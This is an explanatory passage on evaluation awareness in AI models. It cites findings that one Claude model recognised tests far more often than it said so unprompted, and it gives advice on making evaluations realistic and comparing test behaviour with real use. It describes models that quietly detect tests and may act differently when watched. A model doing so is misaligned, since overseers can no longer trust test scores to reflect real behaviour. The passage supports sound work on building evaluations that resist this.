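Reading the model's reasoning may not show whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

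Invented companies make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested, because a company number made of zeros, or a supplier with no trace outside four pages, is an obvious clue. Real companies are safer to use if the snapshot is newer than the training data, because the model can't have memorised the latest changes. The questions should look real as well. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next reply. Models tested this way suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use.

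A developer with access to real conversations can also check whether the assistant behaves the same way in them as in the test. If it opens four pages per company in the test but only one for real users, the test scores overstate how well it does in real use.
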